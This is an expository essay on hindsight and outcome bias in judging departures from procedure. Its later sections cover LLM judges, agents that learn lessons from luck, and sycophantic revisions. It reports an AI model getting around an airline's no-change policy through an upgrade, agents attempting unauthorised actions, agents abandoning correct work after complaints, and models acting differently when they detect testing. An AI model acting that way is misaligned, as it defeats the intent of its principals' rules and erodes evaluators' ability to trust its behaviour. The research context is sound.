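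Reviewers could easily adopt this remedy. For the nurse who gave an early dose, they might have to write down one way the patient could have recovered after the dose and one way the patient could have died while the nurse waited another hour.

Motavalli and Nestel report that replaying events on video can increase hindsight bias, because viewers see each step lead smoothly to the result. Trainers sometimes use video because they believe it reduces the bias. An animation of a flight's last minutes might also bias an inquiry, especially if it leaves out everything else the crew was attending to.

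### How much of the effect runs through probability

Kneer and Skoczeń compared several remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one scenario, a strawberry farmer houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides it won't flood this year and spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens. Either the river stays low, or an unforeseen downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. In the other scenario, a driver tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a normally deserted highway. Either the road is empty, or he hits another car and injures its driver.

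Compared with people who read that the river stayed low, people who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. They also blamed her more and wanted to punish her more. A statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates of probability and negligence explained nearly all the extra blame, but only about a third of the extra punishment, and about a quarter of it in the driving scenario.

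This kind of analysis cannot show which judgement came first. Someone may decide to blame the farmer and then choose a probability to match. Kamin and Rachlinski's students may have done something similar. Those who wanted the operator gave average probabilities of 16% before the flood and 18% after it, while those who did not gave about 7% in both cases. The flood changed how many students wanted the operator much more than it changed the average probability in either group.

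A better test is to fix the probability and see whether the extra blame disappears. Kneer and Skoczeń did this by adding an expert witness, who said in the farmer's case that there had been a 5% chance of a flood. They also tested two other remedies, having people estimate the probability before learning the ending and having them read both possible endings before learning which one had happened. The table gives the effect of the bad ending as *d*, in standard deviations, and includes an experiment in which people judged a lucky and an unlucky person side by side.

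| Remedy | Farmer: blame | Farmer: punishment | Driver: blame | Driver: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Estimate the probability first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.91 |
| Hear an expert's probability | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Judge both people side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | Under 0.28 | 0.74 |

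The expert brought the two groups' estimates of the flood's probability close together (*d* fell from 0.66 to 0.10), and the difference in their judgments of negligence was no longer statistically significant. The effect on blame and punishment fell by nearly half in the farmer's case, but only by about a quarter in the driver's. Differences in estimated probability therefore explain part, but not all, of why people blame an unlucky person more. Many readers resisted the expert, and more than half of them still put the chance of a flood above 5%.

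Estimating the probability first was less reliable. In the farmer's case, the results did not differ significantly from those of people who made no estimate, and in the driver's case the outcome affected blame slightly more than it did with no remedy. Reading both endings worked better, particularly for punishment in the farmer's case. Arkes and colleagues asked the neuropsychologists to do something similar, but here the experimenters supplied the alternative.

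The heart-operation experiments suggest that stating the probability may not help much. Everyone in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues knew the operation's death rate, yet the outcome still had a large effect on their ratings. This does not contradict Kneer and Skoczeń's results, because they asked about negligence and blame, while Aiyer's participants rated how good the decision was. Even if a hospital added a risk figure to every file, reviewers could still judge more harshly after a death.

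### Judging two cases side by side

Kneer and Machery found in *No luck for moral luck* that most people blame a lucky and an unlucky person equally when they compare the two cases directly. Philosophers who write about moral luck often assume that people will blame the unlucky person more. Kneer and Machery described two mothers who each leave a two-year-old beside a bath for five minutes to answer the telephone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's son waits where she left him. Of the 95 people who read both stories, 87% blamed the mothers equally and 64% gave them equal punishment.

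In another pair of stories, a toymaker uses paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and does not test it. The paint is safe in one story, and three children die in the other. The table compares the effect of the bad outcome on people who read one story with its effect on people who read both.

| | Blame, one story | Blame, both stories | Punishment, one story | Punishment, both stories |
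|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Paint | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.64 |

In the toymaker's case, reading both stories hardly reduced the average effect of the outcome on blame, although 83% of the people who read both blamed the two men equally. The other 17% accounted for the entire difference. Comparison may therefore help a typical reviewer more than one would expect from the averages, but a panel could still include someone who thinks that results matter in their own right. The outcome still affected punishment when people compared the cases directly, and many people seem to consider that fair.

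Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Overcoming the outcome bias* that comparing two people increased outcome bias, although they had expected a reduction. Participants evaluated someone with fair intentions and a bad result, someone with selfish intentions and a good result, or both together. Those who saw both gave more weight to the results than those who saw only one. In another experiment, participants recommended how much money to entrust to investment managers, and again relied more on outcomes when they compared two managers.

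The two sets of experiments used different kinds of comparison. Anna and Beth did exactly the same thing, so a reader who blames Anna more has to accept that luck is the only reason. Sezer and colleagues paired people whose intentions and results both differed. They think seeing two people at once made it harder to attend to intentions. When they drew attention to intentions before revealing results, participants who judged both people together relied less on the outcome.

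Gino also co-wrote this paper. The other three authors state that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data. Their statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for papers Gino co-wrote.

An airline that wants to use comparison should therefore choose the second case carefully. If a crew continued an approach against the manual and ran off the runway, reviewers could compare that crew with one that did the same thing in the same conditions and landed safely. If they instead compared a sound departure from procedure that failed with an unsound one that worked, as a manager might when choosing between two captains for promotion, they could rely on the outcomes even more.

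### Withholding the outcome from reviewers

A reviewer who never learns the outcome cannot be influenced by it. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, 24% of the first group thought the precaution necessary, compared with 57% of everyone who knew about the flood. This gives an idea of how much difference withholding the outcome could make, but some of the gap might arise because the first group was planning for the future while the others were deciding whether to blame someone.

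In medicine's long-established clinicopathological conferences, a physician works through a difficult case in front of colleagues and commits to a diagnosis before a pathologist reveals the correct one. Collins writes in *Hindsight* that the audience often decides afterwards that the case was easy and thinks less of the presenter. In a 1988 study, Dawson and colleagues interrupted eight of these conferences and asked half of the audience to give probabilities for possible diagnoses before the answer was revealed. A hospital discussing a departure from protocol could likewise collect everyone's written verdict before telling them what happened to the patient.

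Motavalli and Nestel suggest something similar for simulator training. In their example, a medical student treats a patient whose blood pressure is falling and calls for help only after a cardiac arrest. In the discussion afterwards, the student says he should have called much earlier, and the others resolve to do the same. Nobody discusses how he could have known that an arrest was coming, or what he would have lost by sending the only nurse away. The trainer could stop the exercise before the arrest and discuss then whether to call for help, or run some exercises in which the patient never gets worse. Motavalli and Nestel base these proposals on theory and did not test them.

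Forensic science has a comparable procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner records what a smudged fingerprint shows before seeing the suspect's prints, so that those prints cannot influence the reading. The procedure is meant to prevent a different bias, but it also has people write down their judgment before they see the information that could mislead them.

Hiding the outcome is harder in a real review, because reviews usually start after someone or something has been harmed. Kamin and Rachlinski doubted that a court could keep a jury from realising there had been an accident. When they wrote, courts already commonly split trials so that jurors decided negligence before hearing about damages, which may lead jurors to hold defendants liable less often. But splitting a trial to hide the accident itself was unprecedented. A pilot reviewing Flight 1549 would also recognise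 it from the first line of the file and know how it ended.

If a hospital reviews departures only when they end in harm, removing the outcome from the file hides very little, because the reviewer can guess it. With the earlier failure rates of 4% for sound departures and 12% for unsound ones, receiving the file should by itself lower the reviewer's estimate that the departure was sound from 50% to 25%. The hospital could avoid most of this drop by adding three randomly chosen harmless departures for every harmful one. The reviewer's estimate before reading a file would then be about 45%. Reviewers would have four times as many files to read, but they would also find some of the unsound departures that happened to work.

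Where mixing is too expensive, a hospital could at least hide from reviewers how serious the harm was. The anaesthesiologists in Caplan's study judged care more harshly when an injury was permanent, so hiding the severity should remove some of the bias even if reviewers know that something went wrong.

The person who prepares the file for blind reviewers may know the outcome. The psychiatrists who heard about a homicide began to emphasise passages about risk to others, and a file-writer could do the same by including every warning sign and leaving out the distractions. To avoid this, the writer would have to include everything the operator had to deal with, even if it later proved irrelevant. When the records are poor, blind reviewers also lose any fair inferences they could have drawn from the outcome. Wittlin's distinction between establishing the circumstances and judging the action suggests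 dividing the work between two teams. One would use the outcome to help establish the facts, and the other would judge the decision without knowing the outcome.

### Records made at the time and independent estimates of risk

An operator can also protect a decision from hindsight by recording the reasons for it before the result is known. A useful record would include what the operator knew, what the procedure required, which other options were available and why departing from it seemed safer. Investigators then depend less on memory, which the outcome may have altered. This may have happened to the Air Canada technician who recalled almost catching the fuel error.

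The best evidence that better records reduce outcome bias is indirect. Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses, which luck often decides. Coaches sharply lowered their ratings after a narrow loss, and three times as many players left or lost their places as after a narrow win. The bias was weaker when the coaches' ratings drew on more complete objective measures of performance. But Ferguson did not assign measures to coaches at random, so something else about those ratings could explain the difference.

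In vignette experiments, the outcome changes readers' ratings even when they all have the same account of what the decision-maker knew. A complete record gives reviewers less reason to draw conclusions from the outcome, but they may still do so.

Records also have practical problems. A nurse can write a note while waiting for a doctor to ring back, but Sullenberger had three and a half minutes to land an aircraft. In an emergency like his, the record has to come from a voice recorder, and people under pressure do not say everything they are thinking. If staff expect managers to use their notes in disciplinary cases, they may write to defend themselves.

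Independent experts can supply an estimate of the risk. Kneer and Skoczeń chose the estimate that the expert gave in their experiments, but a real expert who knew that three people had drowned might have put the chance of a flood at 15% instead of 5%. Readers would then have received a biased estimate with an expert's authority behind it. Experts should therefore give their estimates before they learn the outcome, and preferably without hearing one another's.

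Experts need to estimate the risk of following the procedure as well as the risk of departing from it. If an expert says only that a departure had a 4% chance of losing the aircraft, a reviewer might consider it reckless, even if following the procedure had a 10% chance. The simulator trials after Flight 1549 were useful partly because they examined an option that the captain had rejected.

Records and experts work best together because, on Hedden's argument, a judge needs both before setting the outcome aside. A record made at the time can show what the operator knew, and experts who do not know the outcome can help to establish how strongly that knowledge favoured each course of action.

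### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports them. Withholding the outcome comes first because it removes the cause of the problem, although researchers have studied it much less in real reviews than in the laboratory.

| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces the effect of the outcome | Tested on someone who broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the outcome | Strong in experiments, with few trials in real reviews | Only for estimates of probability |
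| Give reasons for other outcomes, or read both endings | Several experiments, with partial success | Yes, the speeding driver |
| Hear an expert's estimate of the risk | Two experiments, with partial success | Yes, the speeding driver |
| Compare two cases | Helps when only luck differs, but can backfire otherwise | Yes, the speeding driver |
| Estimate the probability first | Small and inconsistent effects | Yes, the speeding driver |
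| Record reasons at the time | Indirect evidence only | No |
| Warn reviewers about hindsight | Mostly failures | No |

The speeding driver is a poor stand-in for a pilot or nurse who departs from procedure to keep people safe. He broke a traffic law to test his car, and obeying it would have endangered nobody, so a reviewer who ignores the outcome should still criticise him. A more relevant experiment would describe a crew that skips a checklist item because following it looks more dangerous, vary whether the aircraft survives, and give some of the reviewers one of these remedies. The best remedy would lead reviewers to judge the crew similarly whether or not the aircraft survived, without making them lenient towards a crew that skipped the item for no good reason.

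## Outcome effects in judgements by and about AI systems

Withholding an outcome is easier when the reviewer is a language model, a program trained to predict text, than when the reviewer is a person. A pilot who has read about Flight 1549 cannot forget how it ended, but anyone can open a new session of a model and give it a file that stops before the landing. A famous accident may still be in the model's training data, though an ordinary incident on a hospital ward is unlikely to be. How useful it is to withhold the outcome depends on how much outcomes affect the model's judgements.

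### Language models as judges

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Two of the experiments came from Kneer and Skoczeń's work on negligence and blame, apparently the study about a farmer whose fruit pickers might be caught in a flood. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

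In the first, the model estimated how probable the harm was, learned whether it had happened, and then rated the probability again along with recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. Among people, the largest effect of a bad outcome was *d* = 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects on the six ratings ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro showed a significant effect only on the two ratings of probability, but it gave 28 valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 99 for GPT-4.

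These figures exaggerate the difference between models and people, because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88, against 1.62). The same gap in points would therefore produce a *d* nearly twice as large for a model, which could turn 0.83 into about 1.5. That is enough to explain the smallest of the models' effects, but not Claude 2.1's effect of 5.77 on negligence. A hundred answers from one model are also more like repeated answers from one judge than like answers from a hundred independent judges.

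In the second experiment, the models read both endings before rating anything, a procedure that had reduced the outcome effect in people. GPT-4 put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid answers, and its negligence ratings no longer differed significantly between endings. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. For Claude 2.1, reading both endings reduced the effect on negligence ratings but increased the effects on blame and punishment.

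| Effect of the bad ending on Claude 2.1 (*d*) | One ending | Both endings |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Almost every effect grew for Llama 2. The two experiments also differed in that only the first required an estimate before the outcome was revealed. Even so, a hospital could not have assumed that a remedy tested on people would work on whichever model it used.

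Research from 2026 covers newer models and clinical records. Matsuura and colleagues compared models' judgements of clinical timelines with and without later data, and found that the judgements shifted. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) describes these shifts as consistent with hindsight. A shift is not necessarily an error. If a later blood test shows that a patient had an infection, a model can reasonably conclude that an earlier fever was more important than it looked. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that a doctor should have known this before the test.

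Jhang designed an experiment that separates these two judgements. It uses 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and four kinds of question, asked in separate sessions. The table uses invented answers to show how the comparison works.

| What the model is told and asked | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| The situation only: how likely is this outcome? | 40% |
| The outcome happened: how likely would it have seemed from the situation alone? | 60% |
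| The same, with an instruction to set the outcome aside | 50% |
| The outcome happened: how likely is it? | 97% |

The first answer is a foresight estimate. The second should be the same but is 20 points higher, and the instruction removed half of that shift in the third. The correct answer to the last question is 100%, because the model has been told that the outcome happened, so that question checks whether the model uses this information. Jhang repeats the questions with the other outcome and averages the results, much as Fischhoff gave different readers different endings to the same campaign.

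Unlike a person, who may remember an earlier forecast, a model in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier answers. This design can therefore test the same judge with and without the outcome, whereas Fischhoff had to compare different groups of students. But the situations come from a public collection, and some may have been in a model's training data. Jhang therefore avoids claiming that a difference between the answers is purely hindsight bias.

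Jhang mainly tested whether asking a model for several weighted estimates would reduce this and four other kinds of bias. The experiments covered six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 45 tests fixed in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. The only effect larger than the minimum Jhang had considered important was an increase in gpt-oss-120b's errors on the last type of question, where it already had the outcome.

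### When a case file contains the future

A model can also learn an outcome by accident. Researchers often test clinical models on real patient records, parts of which were written after the diagnosis was known. A discharge summary might describe a patient's first symptoms in a way that fits the disease the doctors eventually found. A model that reads this description has information about the diagnosis that the doctor who first saw the patient lacked.

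*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines this problem in tests built from American hospital records. If hindsight raised every model's score by the same amount, a hospital could still tell which of two models was better. But it could badly misjudge whether either was safe enough to use, because that depends on each model's absolute score.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) judges a model's decisions at a series of checkpoints in each patient's record, instead of judging only the final diagnosis. In a comparison run, the researchers gave the model all the objective evidence in the record at every checkpoint, including results from later in the patient's stay, and asked what it would do at that moment. Some answers relied on evidence that did not exist yet. The researchers counted only explicit references to later evidence, so the true number could be higher,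 because a model can use a later test result without mentioning it. Similarly, the Dutch supervisors hardly mentioned the outcome in their feedback on a resident's reasoning.

The project also divides the reviewing, much like the two-team arrangement for human inquiries. One review scores clinical quality. A separate check draws on the later evidence and the exact information the model had received, but does not score quality. If a model cites a high potassium level, for example, this check can establish whether the model made it up or took it from a test done the next day.

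### Agents that learn from results

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over several steps, for example by running software tools. Some agents write down lessons after each task and read them before the next. This lets them learn without retraining, but it also means that chance results can influence later decisions. If a sound choice fails because of bad luck, the agent might write a lesson against that choice.

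Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 models. The lesson-writing instructions came, with small changes, from ReasoningBank, a published method that uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each of 256 invented tasks had two interchangeable tools, and a log showed how often each had worked. In one example, the better tool for exporting sales records had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60%).
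2. A scripted agent used one of the tools. Nakayashiki assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error.
3. A model read an account of the run and wrote a lesson from it.
4. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

The note could be the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. One more failure would have lowered the better tool's success rate in the example only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it should not have changed the choice of tool. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

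| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the previous run's result affected the models' choices with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. After the sound choice, a failure rather than a success raised the rate of bad choices by 11.5 points with the lesson (11.6 − 0.1) and by 0.3 points with the note (0.4 − 0.1), a difference of 11.2 points. The models changed tools mainly when they read about both the failure and the lesson drawn from it. The failure alone had almost no effect, and neither did the lesson when the previous run had succeeded.

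A failure can sometimes be a fair reason to change tools, because if the better tool's server has just gone down, the next run may fail too. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points in the other half, where the failure could reasonably be taken as a sign of a lasting fault. But models given only the irrelevant note had the same reason to change tools and hardly ever did. The lesson added no information about the tools, since the model already had the log and the result.

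The practical harm depends on how much the tools' failure rates differ. In the sales example, choosing the worse tool adds about 24 percentage points to the chance of failure. An 11.2-point rise in bad choices would therefore cause about 2.7 extra failures in every 100 runs that follow an unlucky failure. That increase is small, but it could recur because a lesson might stay in an agent's memory for many runs.

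### Lucky successes and differences between models

After the worse tool happened to succeed, the corresponding measure was only 0.2 points. This differs from the experiments on people, who rated poor choices more favourably when they paid off. It is also little evidence that one lucky success starts the kind of drift Dekker describes. But Nakayashiki asked the models what to do next, whereas most of the human experiments asked people to rate a past decision. A model might rate a lucky choice too highly and still identify the other tool as better from the log. The experiment also used a single lesson each time, and drift normally takes many.

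ReasoningBank's instructions may explain some of the difference. Under them, the model must consider why a failed run went wrong and propose ways to prevent the failure, which assumes that something was wrong with how the agent acted. A hospital incident form that covers only what went wrong rests on the same assumption. In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the model advised switching to the other tool if an error occurred. The next session used the other tool from the start, although no error had occurred.

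The effect also varied widely between models. With either the standard lesson or the irrelevant note, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a sound choice, whether that choice had succeeded or failed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The other six were more susceptible. With the irrelevant note, five of them never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, and Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 4.3% of the time. The next table shows how often these six chose it with a lesson, and how well two changes to the writing instructions worked.

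| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson written after judging the decision | Same instruction for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

The first change told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given the information available at the time, and to recommend something different only if it was not. Across all 11 models, this lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second change used the same instruction after both results and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither change worked for Mistral Large 4, and the first did little for Qwen 3.8 Max or Kimi K3.

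The first change resembles the warning that Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave, except that the model had to assess the decision before writing. The second is closer to a review board that uses the same form for good and bad outcomes. Nakayashiki did not test either change on a failure caused by a broken tool. A model that has learned to discount failures might also discount that one and keep using the tool.

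Following a mistaken lesson is a different problem from obeying a bad order. In another version, the note ordered the model to use the worse tool and gave no reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed four times, yet both were susceptible to lessons written after a failure. A company that tested only whether its agents ignore suspicious orders would have missed this susceptibility.

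These results come from a simple, artificial setting. The chosen tools were never run, real agents usually have more than two options, and many will not have a reliable log of past runs. Each model also read lessons it had written itself, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them. Nakayashiki registered the analysis before the main run, and the answers were scored by a fixed rule. But nobody has replicated the experiment, and no outside human reviewer has assessed it. Language models did most of the design and drafting and all of the reviewing, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was also a subject.

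### Records made before a complaint

Nakayashiki's models changed their behaviour after reading about a failure. An agent can also abandon sound work because someone complains about it. Suppose an agent has written a program that passes every test, and the user replies only that it is wrong. The complaint is weak evidence of a fault because the user has not mentioned a case that failed.

In *Thinking in Bets*, the former poker player Annie Duke recommends writing down what one believes, why, and how confidently before learning how a decision turns out. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, adapts this advice to agents and treats a user's complaint as the outcome. Before reading the user's reply, the agent lists its main claims, the checks that support each one, and its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and it then uses this list to decide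 what to do next.

| The agent's earlier confidence | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault, and revise only if it is real |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before changing anything | Fix the part the complaint is about |

Bui tested five of Google's Gemini models and measured how often an agent broke correct work after a mistaken complaint. In one set of software reviews, agents did this in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases without the list, depending on the model, and in at most 0.23% when they wrote the list before reading the complaint. Writing the same list afterwards helped very little.

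The comparison between the two lists is useful because the other evidence for making records at the time, such as Ferguson's on football coaches, is indirect. Bui varied only the timing of the agent's record and found that it mattered a great deal. A record made afterwards may fail because the complaint has already influenced the agent's memory of how strong its evidence was. People's memories may change in a similar way, but the experiment tested only models, all from one company.

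Bui found that telling agents to be stubborn protected correct work only by making them reject valid corrections as well. The list may have a milder version of this problem. On a set of difficult academic questions, it reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of abandoning correct answers from 20% to 6.2%, but final accuracy stayed at 58.8%, apparently because the model also corrected fewer of its real mistakes. The weakest model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, improved from 27.6% to 44.1%.

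The list is also about an agent's own work, while an inquiry judges somebody else's. The closest equivalent for an inquiry is to collect reviewers' written verdicts before revealing the outcome.

### Judging an agent that departs from a rule

An agent's log can include every message, reading and tool result it received before it acted. By Sanchirico's argument, the outcome should then be less useful as evidence about the agent than about a human operator, who may have heard or noticed something that nobody recorded. But the log may be less informative about why the agent acted. Bui cites earlier research suggesting that a model's written reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer.

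In its November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described a simulated customer-service test in which a customer wanted to change a flight booked on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy did not allow changes to such tickets, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse. Instead, the model suggested first upgrading to a different cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changing the flight, which was allowed for tickets in that cabin.

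The test scored this as a failure, but Anthropic described it as a legitimate and insightful solution. Anthropic acknowledged that finding ways around intended limits could be a serious fault in other situations. As the model's developer, it had an interest in the more favourable description.

These opposite verdicts are not evidence of outcome bias, because there was only one outcome. The test compared the model's actions with an expected answer, while Anthropic considered whether the actions were allowed and helped the customer. A test for outcome bias would need a second version in which the model suggested the same route on the same information, but something went wrong by chance, such as the new flight selling out after the customer had paid for the upgrade.

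The disagreement is about whether the model departed from the policy at all. Each step complied with the wording, but together they defeated the apparent purpose of selling a cheaper ticket that customers cannot change. An experiment on rules helps explain why people might disagree. The researchers varied whether an act broke a rule's wording, whether it defeated the rule's purpose, and whether that purpose was morally good. People's ratings of how far the act broke the rule rose by about two points when it defeated a good purpose, but when it defeated a bad one they rose by only about a third of a point, which was not statistically significant. Almeida and colleagues repeated the experiment with four AI models, all of which also gave more weight to good purposes.

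Someone may therefore see the upgrade as a violation if they think the airline's rule keeps basic fares low for everyone, but not if they think it exists only to charge customers more. The model could have avoided the problem by asking the airline, since a customer who wants a different flight can usually wait a few minutes. A rule like the one for nuclear operators would not have excused a departure here, because there was no emergency.

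The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took a stricter approach in a report of August 2026. It recorded unauthorised actions even when the target rejected them, so the target's defences did not affect how the agent was judged. If an agent attempts an unauthorised action in 20 of 100 runs and the target blocks 18 of them, an evaluator who counts only successful attempts will report a rate of 2%. A company that uses the same agent with a weaker target could face a rate close to 20%. The earlier risk model of a nuclear plant had the same problem because it counted an operator's error only if damage followed.

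Neither a blocked attempt nor a successful one proves that the agent made an unsound choice. The evaluator still has to ask what the agent knew, whether it had reason to think it had permission, and what else it could have done. Captain Pearson also broke a rule while believing that someone had cleared him to. But an agent's instructions are usually on file, so evaluators can check what permission it had more easily than Lockwood's inquiry could when witnesses contradicted one another.

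People might also judge an AI system differently from a person who did the same thing. They could be harsher on machines in general, or more affected by a bad outcome when a machine caused it. An experiment can separate these possibilities with four versions of a story in which either a nurse or an AI system gives a dose early, and the patient either recovers or dies. If people rate the machine one point lower than the nurse whether the patient recovers or dies, they are harsher on machines but no more sensitive to the outcome. If the death lowers the nurse's rating by one point and the machine's by two, the outcome has a larger effect on judgements of the machine.

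The experimenter would need to give the nurse and the machine the same information and say who was supervising each. Otherwise readers might assume that the machine had better data, or blame the hospital for letting the machine act alone.

### Running the same decision again

If a company has saved the exact state of an AI agent and its test environment, it can rerun both many times from the moment before a decision. It can then use the results to estimate how risky the decision was, instead of judging it by a single outcome. Investigators cannot do this with an airline captain, who would remember the original flight.

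If the company restarts the agent just before the decision, it learns how often the agent would choose to depart from the procedure. To learn how risky the departure is, the company has to fix that choice and repeat what follows. It must then do the same with the choice to follow the procedure, so that it can compare the two risks.

The number of runs determines how precise the answer is. The table uses the 4% and 10% from situation A and gives the usual 95% margin of error.

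| Runs of each option | Departure | Procedure | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% ± 3.8 | 10% ± 5.9 | 6 points ± 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 4% ± 1.2 | 10% ± 1.9 | 6 points ± 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 4% ± 0.4 | 10% ± 0.6 | 6 points ± 0.7 |

The company could be confident that departing was safer after a thousand runs of each option, but not after a hundred. Rare failures require many more runs, since at failure rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, a thousand runs of each option would produce only about one failure for one and three for the other. Even so, repeated runs provide far better evidence than an accident investigation can usually get. After Flight 1549, investigators had only one simulator run that allowed for the time a crew would need to react.

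More runs do not help if the test differs from the real world. Stanford HAI's *Why Zero Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky* describes this problem in models that predict patient outcomes. Such a model might generate 100 possible futures for a patient and report a 60% risk of return to hospital within 30 days because the patient returns in 60 of them. That figure is a share of simulated futures and need not match the real probability, so a doctor who trusts it might overtreat a patient at low risk.

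Rerunning a decision in simulation gives an accurate failure rate only if the simulation matches real conditions. If a simulated tool fails 4% of the time but the real one fails 12% of the time, even 10,000 runs will put the tool's failure rate near 4%. A company can check for this by comparing its simulated failure rates with records of real use. The check is weakest for departures from procedure, because they often happen in unusual conditions for which there are few records.

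The model may also have changed since the original decision. Nakayashiki and Jhang both used models hosted by other companies, and Jhang could not independently confirm that those companies had changed nothing. A company that wants to repeat a decision faithfully needs to save the model as well as the conversation. An agent might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, for example because the customers' names look invented.

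The choice of what to save and rerun can reintroduce hindsight, for example if the company reruns only the decisions that went badly. The company may also start the rerun too late. An agent might choose sensibly between two bad options after ignoring a warning an hour earlier, much as the Air Transat crew had no choice but to glide once they had lost both engines. To find the earlier mistake, the company would have to restart the agent from a state saved before the warning, when everything still seemed to be going well.
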